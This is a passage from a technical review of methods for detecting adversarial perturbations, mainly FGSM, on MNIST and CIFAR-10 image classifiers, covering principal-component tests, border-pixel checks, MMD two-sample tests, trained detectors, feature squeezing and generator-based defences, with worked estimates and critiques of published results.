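CIFAR-10 does have low-variance directions. Each image has 3,072 values, but Melamed and colleagues found that 216 components account for 95% of the variance. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) also reports that the first few components hold most of the variance. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the last components mostly represent fine detail, where neighbouring pixels differ. FGSM gives each pixel its own sign, regardless of how similar its neighbours are,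 so part of the perturbation falls along these components.

Whether that part stands out depends on its size. The table is based on two assumptions: each attack spreads its change evenly over all 3,072 components, and clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01, a purely illustrative value, along the late components. The Euclidean distance for FGSM follows from the step size, and the other two distances are from the papers.

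| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance | Typical change per component | Whitened variance (clean = 1) | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 10/255 | 2.17 | 0.039 | 16.4 | AUROC 100% |
| Iterative, step 1/255 | 0.43 | 0.008 | 1.6 | AUROC 92.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.169 | 0.003 | 1.1 | no detectable difference |

Clean photographs vary in how much fine detail they have, so a 10% increase would not stand out, but a sixteenfold increase would. The published results follow the same order. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and Carlini and Wagner did not divide the coefficients by their spread, which makes small changes in the last components harder to see.

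Carlini and Wagner's explanation therefore accounts for the MNIST result but not for FGSM on photographs, where the detector seems to respond to a large, irregular perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 result shows that an attack can fool a classifier with a change too small for this kind of test to detect.

### Checking the border directly

If the MNIST detector mostly measures border pixels, a program can check them directly, without PCA. Towards Data Science's *Adversarial Examples* suggests checking whether anyone has altered the background pixels, and calls this check trivial in many cases. Without the clean image for comparison, a detector can't determine which pixels near the strokes were background, but it can check whether the 65 always-black pixels are still 0.

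After clipping, only border pixels with a positive gradient are brighter than black. If each sign is equally likely and independent of the others, about 32 of the 65 have a positive gradient, and the chance that none does is 2⁻⁶⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. The check would then detect practically every FGSM digit unless ε was so small that rounding removed the perturbation. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a fully connected network with inputs from 0 to 1. With standardised inputs or a convolutional network, whole stretches of the border may share a sign or have no gradient. If FGSM lowers the whole border, clipping can return it to black.

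The check raises no false alarms on the 70,000 MNIST images, but only because those same images were used to choose which pixels to check. It would be fairer to choose the pixels from the training digits and count the false alarms among the test digits. Adding pixels that are nearly always 0 would catch patchier changes, but it would also flag clean digits that extend into the margin.

The check would raise more false alarms on digits from other sources. A scanner may record an empty background as level 1 or 2 instead of 0, and the check would then flag every image. Specks of dirt can also trigger it. Yadav and Bottou ask what rules, if any, the makers of MNIST used to discard stray pixels in the original scans, so the clean borders may partly reflect processing that other images have not had. The whitened variance has the same weakness on MNIST, because it magnifies any change along the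 border, whatever the cause.

Ignoring pixel values below 8 would remove the faintest scanner noise. It would also miss FGSM perturbations with ε below about 0.03, but perturbations that small rarely fooled Inkawhich's network.

Moving a digit can also put ink in the border. In *MNIST handwritten digit database*, LeCun lists a classifier with an error rate of 1.22% whose preprocessing consisted of straightening, noise removal, blurring and two-pixel shifts. A shift could push the end of a stroke into a pixel that is otherwise always black, and blurring could spread faint ink into it. LeCun and colleagues say that some classifiers improve when digits are centred by their outer edges instead of their centre of mass. Every digit fits in a 20 by 20 box, so this centring would leave all 384 pixels outside the box at 0, and the check could use all of them.

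Border pixel values can help distinguish these cases from FGSM. A shifted stroke brightens a few adjacent pixels, dirt brightens isolated ones, scanner noise produces a range of faint greys, and a background that is slightly too bright raises every border pixel. Clipped FGSM typically leaves some border pixels at 0 and sets many others to exactly the same grey value, ε. A detector that checks for this mixture should raise fewer false alarms than one that flags any nonzero border pixel, but it would still need testing on noisy and shifted digits.

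## Tests on sets of images and trained detectors

Checking for a peak at ε or for ink in the border requires knowing in advance what FGSM does to an MNIST digit. More general detectors learn the difference from examples. Some compare a set of suspect images with a set of clean ones, and others are neural networks trained on clean and adversarial images.

### Comparing two sets of images

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The assumption that they did is the null hypothesis. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis, which in this case means reporting an attack.

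KS and JSD on pooled pixels also measure a difference between two sets, but they ignore position. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole images. It needs a measure of similarity between two images, called a kernel, and a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the Euclidean distance between them grows. MMD compares the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between the sets:

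$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are images from one set, *y* and *y′* are images from the other, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the clean set, 0.58 within the suspect set and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.18 and MMD is about 0.42. For large sets from the same source, all three averages are nearly equal and MMD is close to 0. The kernel also determines a family of functions that assign each image a score, and MMD equals the largest gap between the two sets' average scores that any of these functions can produce.

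The test depends heavily on the bandwidth σ. Two digits at a distance of 10 have a similarity of about 10⁻²² if σ is 1, 0.61 if σ is 10, and 0.995 if σ is 100. With a very small bandwidth all pairs of images look completely different, and with a very large one they all look the same, so in both cases the test has little information for telling the sets apart.

To get the p-value by resampling, the tester pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes their MMD, repeating this many times. If both sets came from the same source, the original MMD should not be unusually large compared with those of the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the original one. If 120 of 10,000 splits reach that value, the p-value is 0.012.

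The energy distance is a related measure that uses Euclidean distances directly and so needs no bandwidth:

$$\mathrm{ED} = 2\,\overline{\|x-y\|_2} - \overline{\|x-x'\|_2} - \overline{\|y-y'\|_2}$$

### What the tests found on MNIST

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied both measures to sets of 1,000 MNIST images. They used FGSM and three other attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly picks the most useful pixel to change, altered about 20 pixels per digit. An attack on a decision tree, a classifier that follows a series of yes-or-no conditions, altered about one pixel per digit. An attack on a support vector machine, a linear classifier, produced perturbations similar to FGSM's. They also altered digits in three ways that involved no attack.

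The last column of the table gives the smallest set that the MMD test detected in all 200 repetitions, using 10,000 resamplings and a threshold of 0.05.

| Images compared with clean training digits | MMD | Energy distance | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test digits | 0.105 | 130.9 | – |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 | not given |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 | 50 |
| JSMA | 0.140 | 137.6 | 100 |
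| Decision-tree attack | 0.100 | 130.7 | more than 500 |
| Support-vector attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 | 10 |
| Mirrored digits | 0.306 | 135.0 | – |
| Blurred digits | 1.021 | 128.5 | – |
| Subsampled digits | 2.159 | 102.7 | – |

The values are useful mainly for comparison within a column. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so MMD² cannot exceed 2, yet the reported value for subsampled digits is 2.159. The energy distance between two clean sets should be close to 0, but the reported value is 130.9. Both columns seem to include a scaling or offset that Grosse and colleagues do not explain.

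FGSM increases both measures, and a larger step increases them more. Fifty images are enough because averaging removes much of the variation between digits but keeps any change they share. In the rough model of MNIST used earlier, clipped FGSM with ε = 0.275 brightens the background on average and darkens the strokes, which moves the average image by a Euclidean distance of about 3. Two random digits are typically up to 12 apart, so a shift of 3 is hard to see in a single image. The averages of two sets of 50 clean digits are only about 12/√50, or 1.7, apart.

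The test accepted about 95% of clean sets, as expected with a threshold of 0.05. A defender who tested 100 clean sets a day would get about five false alarms a day.

Blurring and subsampling raise MMD more than any of the attacks, and mirroring raises it slightly more than FGSM with ε = 0.07. So a high MMD shows that the images have changed but not why, and digits from a different scanner might also trigger the test. A defender could then check the pixel histogram for the peak that FGSM would leave at ε, since mirroring does not change the histogram at all.

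In Grosse and colleagues' table, blurring raises MMD almost tenfold and slightly lowers the energy distance, but they write that it significantly increases only the energy distance. They may have named the wrong measure in the text.

The researchers also tested each digit class separately, so that variation between classes would not hide the attack. They grouped the altered images by either their original digit or the digit the classifier predicted. Grouping by original digit reduced the number of images needed to detect JSMA from 100 to 50, and 50 images were also enough to detect the decision-tree attack. Grouping by predicted digit gave no improvement for either attack. The paper's text again contradicts its table, describing the predicted digit as the better choice. If the table is right, the gain has little practical value on MNIST, since a defender knows only the classifier's prediction.

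An attacker can also hide a few adversarial images among many clean ones. The test became less reliable as the share of clean images grew. If a fraction *q* of the suspect images is adversarial, the definition of MMD makes its true value *q* times what it would be for a fully adversarial set. Chance differences in MMD shrink only with the square root of the number of images, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/*q*². If 50 images are enough for a pure FGSM set, a set that is 10% FGSM would need about 5,000.

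### Small changes and better kernels

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own optimisation-based attack. The test failed to detect sets of 100 altered MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. They mistakenly describe the resampling procedure as rejecting the null hypothesis when the original MMD is smaller than the shuffled one, but they report the correct fraction as the p-value, so the error probably did not affect their results.

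This is consistent with the earlier FGSM result, because the optimisation-based attack changes the digits much less. It moved MNIST digits an average Euclidean distance of 2.05, compared with 5.9 for the FGSM digits that Xu and colleagues measured. It also has no fixed step, so it is less likely to change all the images in the same way.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the MMD test had failed because of how researchers applied it. They first confirmed the failure on CIFAR-10, where the test with an ordinary Gaussian kernel missed six attacks, including FGSM, and then identified three causes.

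One cause is the kernel. Euclidean distance between photographs gives every pixel equal weight, whereas an attack may matter mostly through its effect on the classifier. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the outputs of a late layer of a trained classifier, where clean and adversarial images differ more clearly. Their kernel combines both comparisons:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-c)\,s(x,y) + c\big]\,q(x,y)$$

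Here *s* is a Gaussian similarity between the layer outputs for the two images, *q* is a Gaussian similarity between the images themselves, and *c* is a number between 0 and 1.

Another cause is that earlier tests did not tune the bandwidth to detect attacks. Gao and colleagues split the data in two. They used one part to choose the values of *c* and both bandwidths that maximized the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation, then ran the test on the other part. Tuning and testing on the same images would make chance differences look real.

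The remaining cause is that adversarial images may not be independent. Suppose an attacker makes four nearly identical versions of each of 125 photographs. The average of these 500 images is about as uncertain as the average of 125 independent images, and about twice as uncertain as that of 500. Ordinary resampling treats the images as independent, so it underestimates how much MMD varies by chance, which leads to false alarms. The researchers instead used the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that preserves the dependence between neighbouring images by giving them similar random weights. They measured modest dependence, with an index 13% to 14% higher at the largest step than for clean images.

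With sets of 500 images and a largest pixel change of 8 grey levels, the new test detected all six attacks more often than the other valid tests did. Two alternatives that used features from earlier detectors flagged clean sets far more often than the permitted 5%, so the researchers excluded them. However, the new test needs a trained classifier, whereas the original test needs only the images. The new test also has to tune its kernel on part of the suspect set.

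Gao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers), but not MNIST. Their results support the claim that the plain Gaussian kernel was the weak point on photographs. They do not show directly whether a better kernel would detect the optimisation-based attack on MNIST digits, but this seems likely because trained detectors can recognise single images from this attack.

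### An eleventh class

A set test can reveal an attack but can't identify which images the attacker altered. To detect individual adversarial images, Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class for them to an MNIST classifier's ten digit classes. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it to produce adversarial versions of the training digits, and trained a new network on the clean and adversarial images. Two thirds of each training batch were clean. Roos's eleventh class, by contrast, contained no adversarial images during training.

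The researchers trained a new network with FGSM images at ε = 0.275, then attacked it with FGSM at other step sizes. They counted an image as detected if the network placed it in the eleventh class, recovered if the network labelled it with the original digit, and an error otherwise.

| ε | Detected | Recovered | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
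| 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |

The network put 0.5% of clean test digits in the eleventh class. Its accuracy on clean digits was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original network. These errors may be a serious drawback where attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were adversarial, about five in every six alarms would be false.

These attacks used the new network's own gradients, but plain FGSM is a weak test of this kind of detector because nothing in its formula discourages detection. FGSM raises the loss for the correct digit, and that loss rises just as much when the network assigns an image to the eleventh class as when it chooses another digit.

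All step sizes in the table are at least 0.2. The same researchers also tested smaller steps, using perturbations they computed on a different network and transferred. With an ordinary ten-class network as the source, the detector detected every FGSM image at ε = 0.275 but only 55.72% at ε = 0.1. When the source network also had an eleventh class, the detection rate at ε = 0.1 was 81.64%.

The classifier still identified the right digit in most of the missed images. With the ordinary network as the source and ε = 0.1, it was right in 42.67% of cases and wrong in 1.61%. Inkawhich's results showed that an attack with so small a step is weak on MNIST anyway.

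### A separate detector

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a separate network to label each image as clean or adversarial. On MNIST, FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.14% to 2.13%. The detector correctly labelled nearly all the clean and adversarial test images. A defender can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

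The detector was also unusually consistent in its failures. Gong and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy on any set of adversarial images was close to either 100% or 0%, and they saw nothing in between. A change in step size could be enough to move it from one extreme to the other. They published the figures for a detector trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03:

| ε in the test | Adversarial images detected |
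|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.30% |

The detector still labelled 99.96% of clean images correctly. For MNIST, Gong and colleagues report only that the results were similar, so the step size at which detection fails on digits is unknown.

Missing small steps matters more on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with a step of 0.007, which is smaller than the 0.01 that this detector nearly always missed. A separate detector also cannot recover the original label, and any image it misses goes to the classifier that the image was designed to fool.

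### Why the detector misses smaller steps

The border pixels of an MNIST digit illustrate one way this can happen, though no one has shown that the networks work this way. Clipped FGSM raises about 32 of the 65 always-black pixels by ε, so their total intensity rises from 0 in a clean digit to about 32ε, or 8.8 for ε = 0.275.

Any boundary between 0 and 8.8 separates these two kinds of training image. Suppose the detector puts it halfway, at 4.4. The table compares this rule with two others that would work equally well on the training images. One flags images with a peak at grey level 70 (a step of 0.275), and the other flags images with any ink in the border.

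| ε | Total border intensity | Flag if total is above 4.4 | Flag a peak at level 70 | Flag any border ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | missed | missed | detected |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | missed | missed | detected |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | detected | missed | detected |
| 0.275 | 8.8 | detected | detected | detected |
| 0.4 | 12.8 | detected | missed | detected |

The published results look most like what the halfway rule would produce. A detector that had learned the peak's exact position would miss larger steps as well as smaller ones, but the detectors caught larger steps at least as often as the step they were trained on. A detector that flagged any border ink would catch all five steps. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the detector may respond to some other measure of noise that grows with ε. If its boundary was also at the halfway point, it would miss steps below 0.015, which fits the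 failure at 0.01.

In this account, the image with ε = 0.1 still has a clear signature. About 285 of its background pixels have the same faint grey value, which produces an obvious peak in the histogram. The detector misses it only because training never required a lower boundary.

Training on smaller steps would meet that requirement. Gong and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to mix several values of ε in adversarial training. Their own results suggest that a detector trained on small steps would also catch larger ones. With the halfway rule, training at ε = 0.05 would put the boundary at 0.8 and catch every step above 0.025. But a lower boundary makes false alarms more likely. A digit whose border pixels all had grey level 4, perhaps from harmless scanner noise, would have a border total of about 1.0 and be flagged.

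*Shapes are not enough* (2026) gives an example of this problem from particle physics. Its researchers trained a detector on clean and adversarial versions of simulated particle collisions, then applied it to clean measurements of real collisions. The detector labelled most of the real collisions correctly but flagged some as adversarial. At decision thresholds above 0.8, it still accepted about 80% of clean events. That may be adequate for studying a classifier's weaknesses, but a detector that rejected a fifth of legitimate images would be hard to use.

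### Attacks missing from the training images

A detector trained on one attack may also fail on another, even when the other attack isn't designed to evade detection. When trained only on FGSM images, Grosse and colleagues' eleven-class network detected 9.63% of JSMA images and misclassified the rest. When trained on JSMA images instead, it detected 77.16% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1, 96.6% at ε = 0.275 and 99.58% at ε = 0.6.

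The amount of misplaced ink may explain the difference. FGSM with ε = 0.275 brightens about 285 background pixels by a total intensity of about 78. JSMA changes about 20 pixels, so it can add at most about 20. A detector trained on FGSM might put its boundary near 39, halfway between 0 and 78, and miss every JSMA image. One trained on JSMA might put its boundary near 10 and catch FGSM even at ε = 0.1, where the misplaced ink totals about 28. This explanation ignores the pixels' positions, which a neural network can also use.

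Gong and colleagues found no such asymmetry. Their FGSM detector failed on JSMA images, and their JSMA detector failed on FGSM images, though they give no figures for either failure. They used a separate detector instead of an extra class, which may explain the disagreement. A single detector trained on both attacks was more than 99% accurate on each. The detector also transferred between ordinary FGSM and the version that aims at a chosen wrong class. This makes sense, because both versions use the same fixed step, though they choose their signs differently.

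Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both kinds of detector and confirmed that they catch nearly all FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST. They then trained the detectors on images from their own attack. The eleven-class network detected 98.5% of new images from that attack and labelled half of the rest correctly, and the separate detector was 98% accurate. So these images differ recognisably from clean digits, even though the MMD test with a plain Gaussian kernel did not detect them in sets of 100.

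These detection rates apply to attackers who do not try to evade the detector, and they did not carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, a detector that caught 70% of attacks also wrongly flagged 40% of clean images. Flagging 40% of all images at random would catch 40% of attacks, so the detector is better than guessing but has little practical use.

### Identifying the attack and its strength

Since detectors respond differently to different attacks, a network might also learn to tell the attacks apart. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) call this reverse engineering and suggest that it could deter attackers by making them easier to trace.

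They attacked photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class selection from a much larger collection called ImageNet, and kept only the images that fooled the classifier. They used five attacks:

- FGSM
- projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack, with a max-norm limit
- PGD with a limit on Euclidean distance
- the Square attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs
- a universal patch, which confines the change to one small area.

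Each of the first four attacks had four strengths, and the patch had one, which made 17 classes. For FGSM, the strengths were 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. The researchers then trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, to identify the class. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| Attacked image | 54.8% |
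| Estimate from JPEG compression | 85.1% |
| Estimate from compressed sensing | 55.4% |

The task is easy with the true perturbation. FGSM uses a fixed step, so a program could calculate its strength without a neural network. PGD took 250 steps of ε/100 each. With a max-norm limit, a pixel whose gradient kept the same sign would reach the limit after 100 steps, while one whose gradient changed sign could finish anywhere between the positive and negative limits. PGD's perturbation would therefore usually contain intermediate values that FGSM never produces.

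A defender normally has only the attacked image, and there the photograph's own detail obscures the perturbation. The accuracy on attacked images also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. Nicholson and Emanuele therefore estimated the perturbation by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the attacked image:

$$\hat{\delta} = x' - x_{\mathrm{JPEG}}$$

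JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and compression brings it back to 0.51, the estimated change, which the researchers call a fingerprint, is 0.02 instead of 0.03. Stronger compression gave almost the same accuracy, 84.5%. Compressed sensing rebuilds the image from a random sample of its pixels, and its fingerprints were hardly more useful than the attacked images.

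Most mistakes involved weak attacks, especially PGD with a Euclidean limit. To test this, the researchers added four more strengths of that attack, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, to the original 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Accuracy with JPEG fingerprints fell from 85% to 72%, but with the true perturbations it was still 97%. The classes were therefore still distinguishable, and the main problem was that the fingerprints estimated the perturbations poorly.

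The perturbations were extremely faint. If the photographs had the usual 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a Euclidean distance of 0.4 spread evenly over them would change each value by about a quarter of a grey level. The detail lost to JPEG compression would often be larger. FGSM is easier to identify when its changes are similarly close to the limits of measurement, because even its weakest version here changed nearly every value by a whole grey level.

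On MNIST, a defender can read FGSM's ε from the peak in the pixel histogram, but Nicholson and Emanuele's network can only choose from the attack strengths in its training data. They suggested training a network to name the attack and estimate ε as a continuous quantity.

Their network also has to assign every image to one of the known attacks, so it would mislabel a new attack as a known one. That could be worse than no answer if someone used the result to accuse an attacker. The researchers proposed training future networks to recognise unfamiliar attacks, but they did not determine whether an attacker could disguise one attack as another.

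## Detecting FGSM by removing the perturbation and comparing

A trained detector needs examples of the attack, but a defender can also detect it using only clean digits. The defender makes a cleaned copy of the suspect image and measures how much the classifier's answer or the image itself changes. Cleaning should hardly affect a genuine digit, but it should remove the perturbation from an adversarial one, so that the classifier no longer gives the wrong answer.

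### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues call their version of this idea feature squeezing. They run the classifier on the image and again on a simplified, or squeezed, copy, and add up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k |g_k(x) - g_k(x_{\text{squeezed}})|$$

Here $g_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to digit *k*. The score is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and 2 if the classifier moves from complete certainty about one digit to complete certainty about another. Suppose the classifier gives "3", "8" and "5" probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for the original image, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 for the squeezed one. The score is then 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6.

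They used two squeezers on MNIST. One reduces the 256 grey levels to a single bit, turning pixels below 0.5 black and the rest white. The other is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. To combine the two, they took the higher score. They set the detection threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it.

### Why a cutoff at 0.5 undoes FGSM

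One-bit squeezing removes a change unless the change carries the pixel across 0.5. A pixel with clean value *v* crosses if it starts below 0.5 and goes up far enough, or starts at or above 0.5 and goes down far enough. Only pixels in the following range can do so:

$$0.5 - \epsilon \le v < 0.5 + \epsilon$$

For ε = 0.3, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Clipping doesn't affect this range, because it never moves a value across 0.5. Both peaks of the MNIST histogram lie outside the range, so the cutoff turns the raised background black again and the lowered stroke pixels white again.

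| Clean value | Sign | After FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Clean pixel, squeezed | FGSM pixel, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | + | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | + | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | − | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Only the pixel at 0.4 ends up different. The one at 0.6 could also have crossed, but FGSM pushed it away from the cutoff.

The rough model of MNIST used earlier gives an estimate of how much of the perturbation survives. In that model, 12% of pixels are grey, and 60% of those lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If FGSM pushes half of them towards the cutoff, about 28 pixels per digit flip, compared with about 440 that FGSM changed. Each flipped pixel changes by a full 1 instead of 0.3, so the improvement is smaller than the drop in the number of changed pixels. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the total change matters, and it falls from about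 128 to 28. The remaining errors lie along the edges of the strokes and make the strokes slightly thicker or thinner.

The protection weakens as ε grows. It fails completely once ε exceeds 0.5, because the cutoff then turns the raised background white.

### Results for FGSM digits

Xu and colleagues tested the squeezers on 100 digits perturbed with FGSM at a step size of about 0.3. The last column includes only images that had fooled the classifier.

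| Squeezer | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on FGSM digits | Successful FGSM images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | 54% | – |
| One bit | 99.33% | 92% | 100% |
| Two bits | not given | not given | 61.5% |
| Median, 2 by 2 window | 99.28% | 61% | 73.1% |
| Median, 3 by 3 window | 98.95% | 59% | 38.5% |

The best combined detector used reduction to one bit per pixel and the 2 by 2 median filter. It also detected every successful FGSM image and flagged 3.98% of clean digits. Across ten attacks on MNIST, it detected 98.15% of the successful adversarial images, with an AUROC of 99.44%.

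The FGSM detection rates come from very few images. Only 46 of the 100 digits fooled the classifier, and the researchers used half of their data to choose the threshold. The other published percentages match 16, 19 and 10 detections out of 26, so the 100% is probably 26 out of 26. A detector with a true rate of 89% would catch all 26 about one time in twenty. The evidence for the accuracy gain is much stronger, because the researchers repeated that test on all 10,000 test digits and measured 93.03% at ε = 0.3.

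Two bits give a poor result because of where the peaks lie. The only allowed values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a background pixel at 0.3 rounds to 0.333 and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 rounds to 0.667. Squeezing therefore makes these changes slightly larger.

The problem with the median filter is that it rearranges the grey background without reducing it. In a 2 by 2 window, the researchers' program takes the larger of the two middle values, so the result is grey whenever at least two of the four pixels are. If FGSM raises each background pixel with a probability of one half, independently of its neighbours, that happens in 11 cases out of 16. With a 3 by 3 window, the result is grey in half of all cases. The new arrangement no longer matches the gradient, which may be why the filter still exposes some attacks. The larger window also distorts clean digits more, and the researchers had to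 raise its threshold from 0.0029 to 0.039 to keep false alarms down.

Feature squeezing detects the effect of a perturbation on the classifier, so it tends to miss attacks that fail. The combined detector flagged only 20% of the attacked MNIST images that the classifier still labelled correctly. A histogram check can also detect failed attacks, because the peak at ε is there whether or not the classifier makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues point out that failed attempts are worth catching because they can reveal an attacker who is still searching for an attack that works.

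The method also depends on pixel values clustering away from the cutoffs. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of squeezers detected only 20.8% of successful FGSM images, although the step was only about 4 grey levels. That combination included reduction to five bits, which leaves permitted values 8.2 levels apart. Photographs have pixels at all levels, so a step of 4 moves about half of them across a rounding boundary. Each of those changes by 8.2 after rounding, so the average change is still about 4. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large for squeezers suited to small ones.

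### Thresholds that a network learns

Adversarial training can produce a similar cutoff inside the classifier, through single-weight filters like those in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With weight *w* and constant −*b*, such a filter turns a pixel of value *v* into

$$\max(0,\; wv - b)$$

which is 0 for every pixel below *b*/*w*. If *w* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, a background pixel that FGSM has raised to 0.3 gives 0, exactly as a clean one does. A white pixel gives 0.7 when clean and 0.4 after FGSM lowers it to 0.7, so this filter removes the change to the background but not the change to the strokes. One-bit squeezing removes both.

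Xu and colleagues compared the one-bit filter, which uses a fixed cutoff, with adversarial training. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network with the filter classified 93.03% of FGSM digits correctly, slightly more than the 92.38% for a network trained on FGSM images. A network trained on images from PGD, the iterative attack, was more accurate than the ordinary network with the filter at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 14.84% without the filter and 94.21% with it, compared with 87.60% for the ordinary network with the filter.

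A learned threshold near 0.3, the ε used in training, would explain the collapse. A background pixel at 0.4 would pass this threshold, but a one-bit filter applied before the network would turn it black. This is an inference from the accuracies, and the trained filters could also fail in some other way.

### Rebuilding the image from a short code

A fixed cutoff suits MNIST because its pixel values cluster around two peaks. Other methods learn from clean images how to clean a suspect one, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Xu and colleagues compared their detector, feature squeezing, with MagNet, Meng and Chen's autoencoder-based defence. With both set to flag 0.40% of clean MNIST digits, MagNet detected 95.61% of the successful attacks and feature squeezing detected 78.75%. The one-bit filter's advantage is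 therefore its simplicity, at least when false alarms have to be rare.

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the autoencoder's decoder the classifier's ten raw scores (one per digit, before conversion to probabilities) in addition to the ten-number code. If the image shows a 3 but the classifier scores 8 highest, the decoder gets conflicting information and produces a poor copy. The detector's score is the average difference between the image and its copy.

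On MNIST, the AUROC was 96.2%. This isn't comparable with the 100% the researchers reported in their principal-component tests, because the iterative attack that produced these adversarial digits penalized large changes much more heavily than in those tests.

They give no result for FGSM, but it should be easier to detect. If the decoder draws a black background, the background pixels raised by a clipped step of 0.25 are enough to add about 0.1 per pixel to the average absolute difference. Leaving an average digit out of the copy entirely would add only 0.13. An attack that makes tiny changes doesn't raise the background this much, so the detector depends on the conflict between the scores and the image.

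### Finding the nearest generated digit

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generator instead of an autoencoder. They trained a GAN on clean digits and then kept its generator *G*, whose input is a short list of numbers *z*. For a suspect image *x*, the program searches for the list that gives the closest generated digit:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

It starts from several random lists of numbers and improves each by gradient descent. The classifier then labels the generated image $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. Since the generator has learned to draw digits on a nearly black background, it should be unable to copy FGSM's scattered grey pixels.

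The remaining squared distance also serves as a detection score. If the generator recovers the clean digit perfectly, this score is the squared length of the perturbation. For the FGSM digits that Xu and colleagues measured, it would be 5.9², or about 35. For a step one third as large, it would be roughly 4, which may be hard to distinguish from the generator's ordinary errors on clean digits. Samangouei and colleagues plotted the trade-off between detection rate and false-positive rate for several values of ε. They found that detection worked well with enough search steps and starting points, but that small FGSM steps were difficult to detect at a low false-positive rate.

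The label-correction tests covered four classifiers at ε = 0.3 and used 200 search steps from each of 10 starting points. In the last column, the attacker computed the perturbation on a substitute network, and the range covers results for two such networks.

| Classifier | Clean, no defence | FGSM, no defence | Defense-GAN, full access | Defense-GAN, substitute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
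| B | 96.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 88.4–90.6% |
| C | 99.6% | 33.1% | 98.9% | 92.2–93.6% |
| D | 99.2% | 3.8% | 98.0% | 91.6–92.7% |

The attacker with full access did less damage than the attacker without it, for every classifier. Full access should have allowed at least as much damage, because an attacker who has it can still use the substitute's perturbation. The likely reason is that the gradient is hard to compute, since the attacker would have to trace it back through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues present this difficulty as a strength. But the attack may have been weak, so the figures from the substitute networks are a better guide to how well the method removes FGSM's perturbation.

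The length of the search also involves a compromise between accuracy on clean digits and accuracy on FGSM digits. In tests on another classifier, accuracy on clean digits rose steadily with more steps, from 92.7% with 25 to 99.6% with 1,600. On FGSM digits, it peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, because the generator began to reproduce part of the perturbation. The number of starting points mattered even more. With 100 steps from a single start, accuracy was only 70.4% on clean digits and 53.3% on FGSM digits, since the search often stopped at a poor match. Twenty starts raised these figures to 99.7% and 94.6%.

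The generator must also be able to copy every clean image. Images of clothing in the MNIST format (Fashion-MNIST) are more varied than digits. At ε = 0.3, accuracy on them was 51.3%, compared with 93.1% for digits under the same settings.

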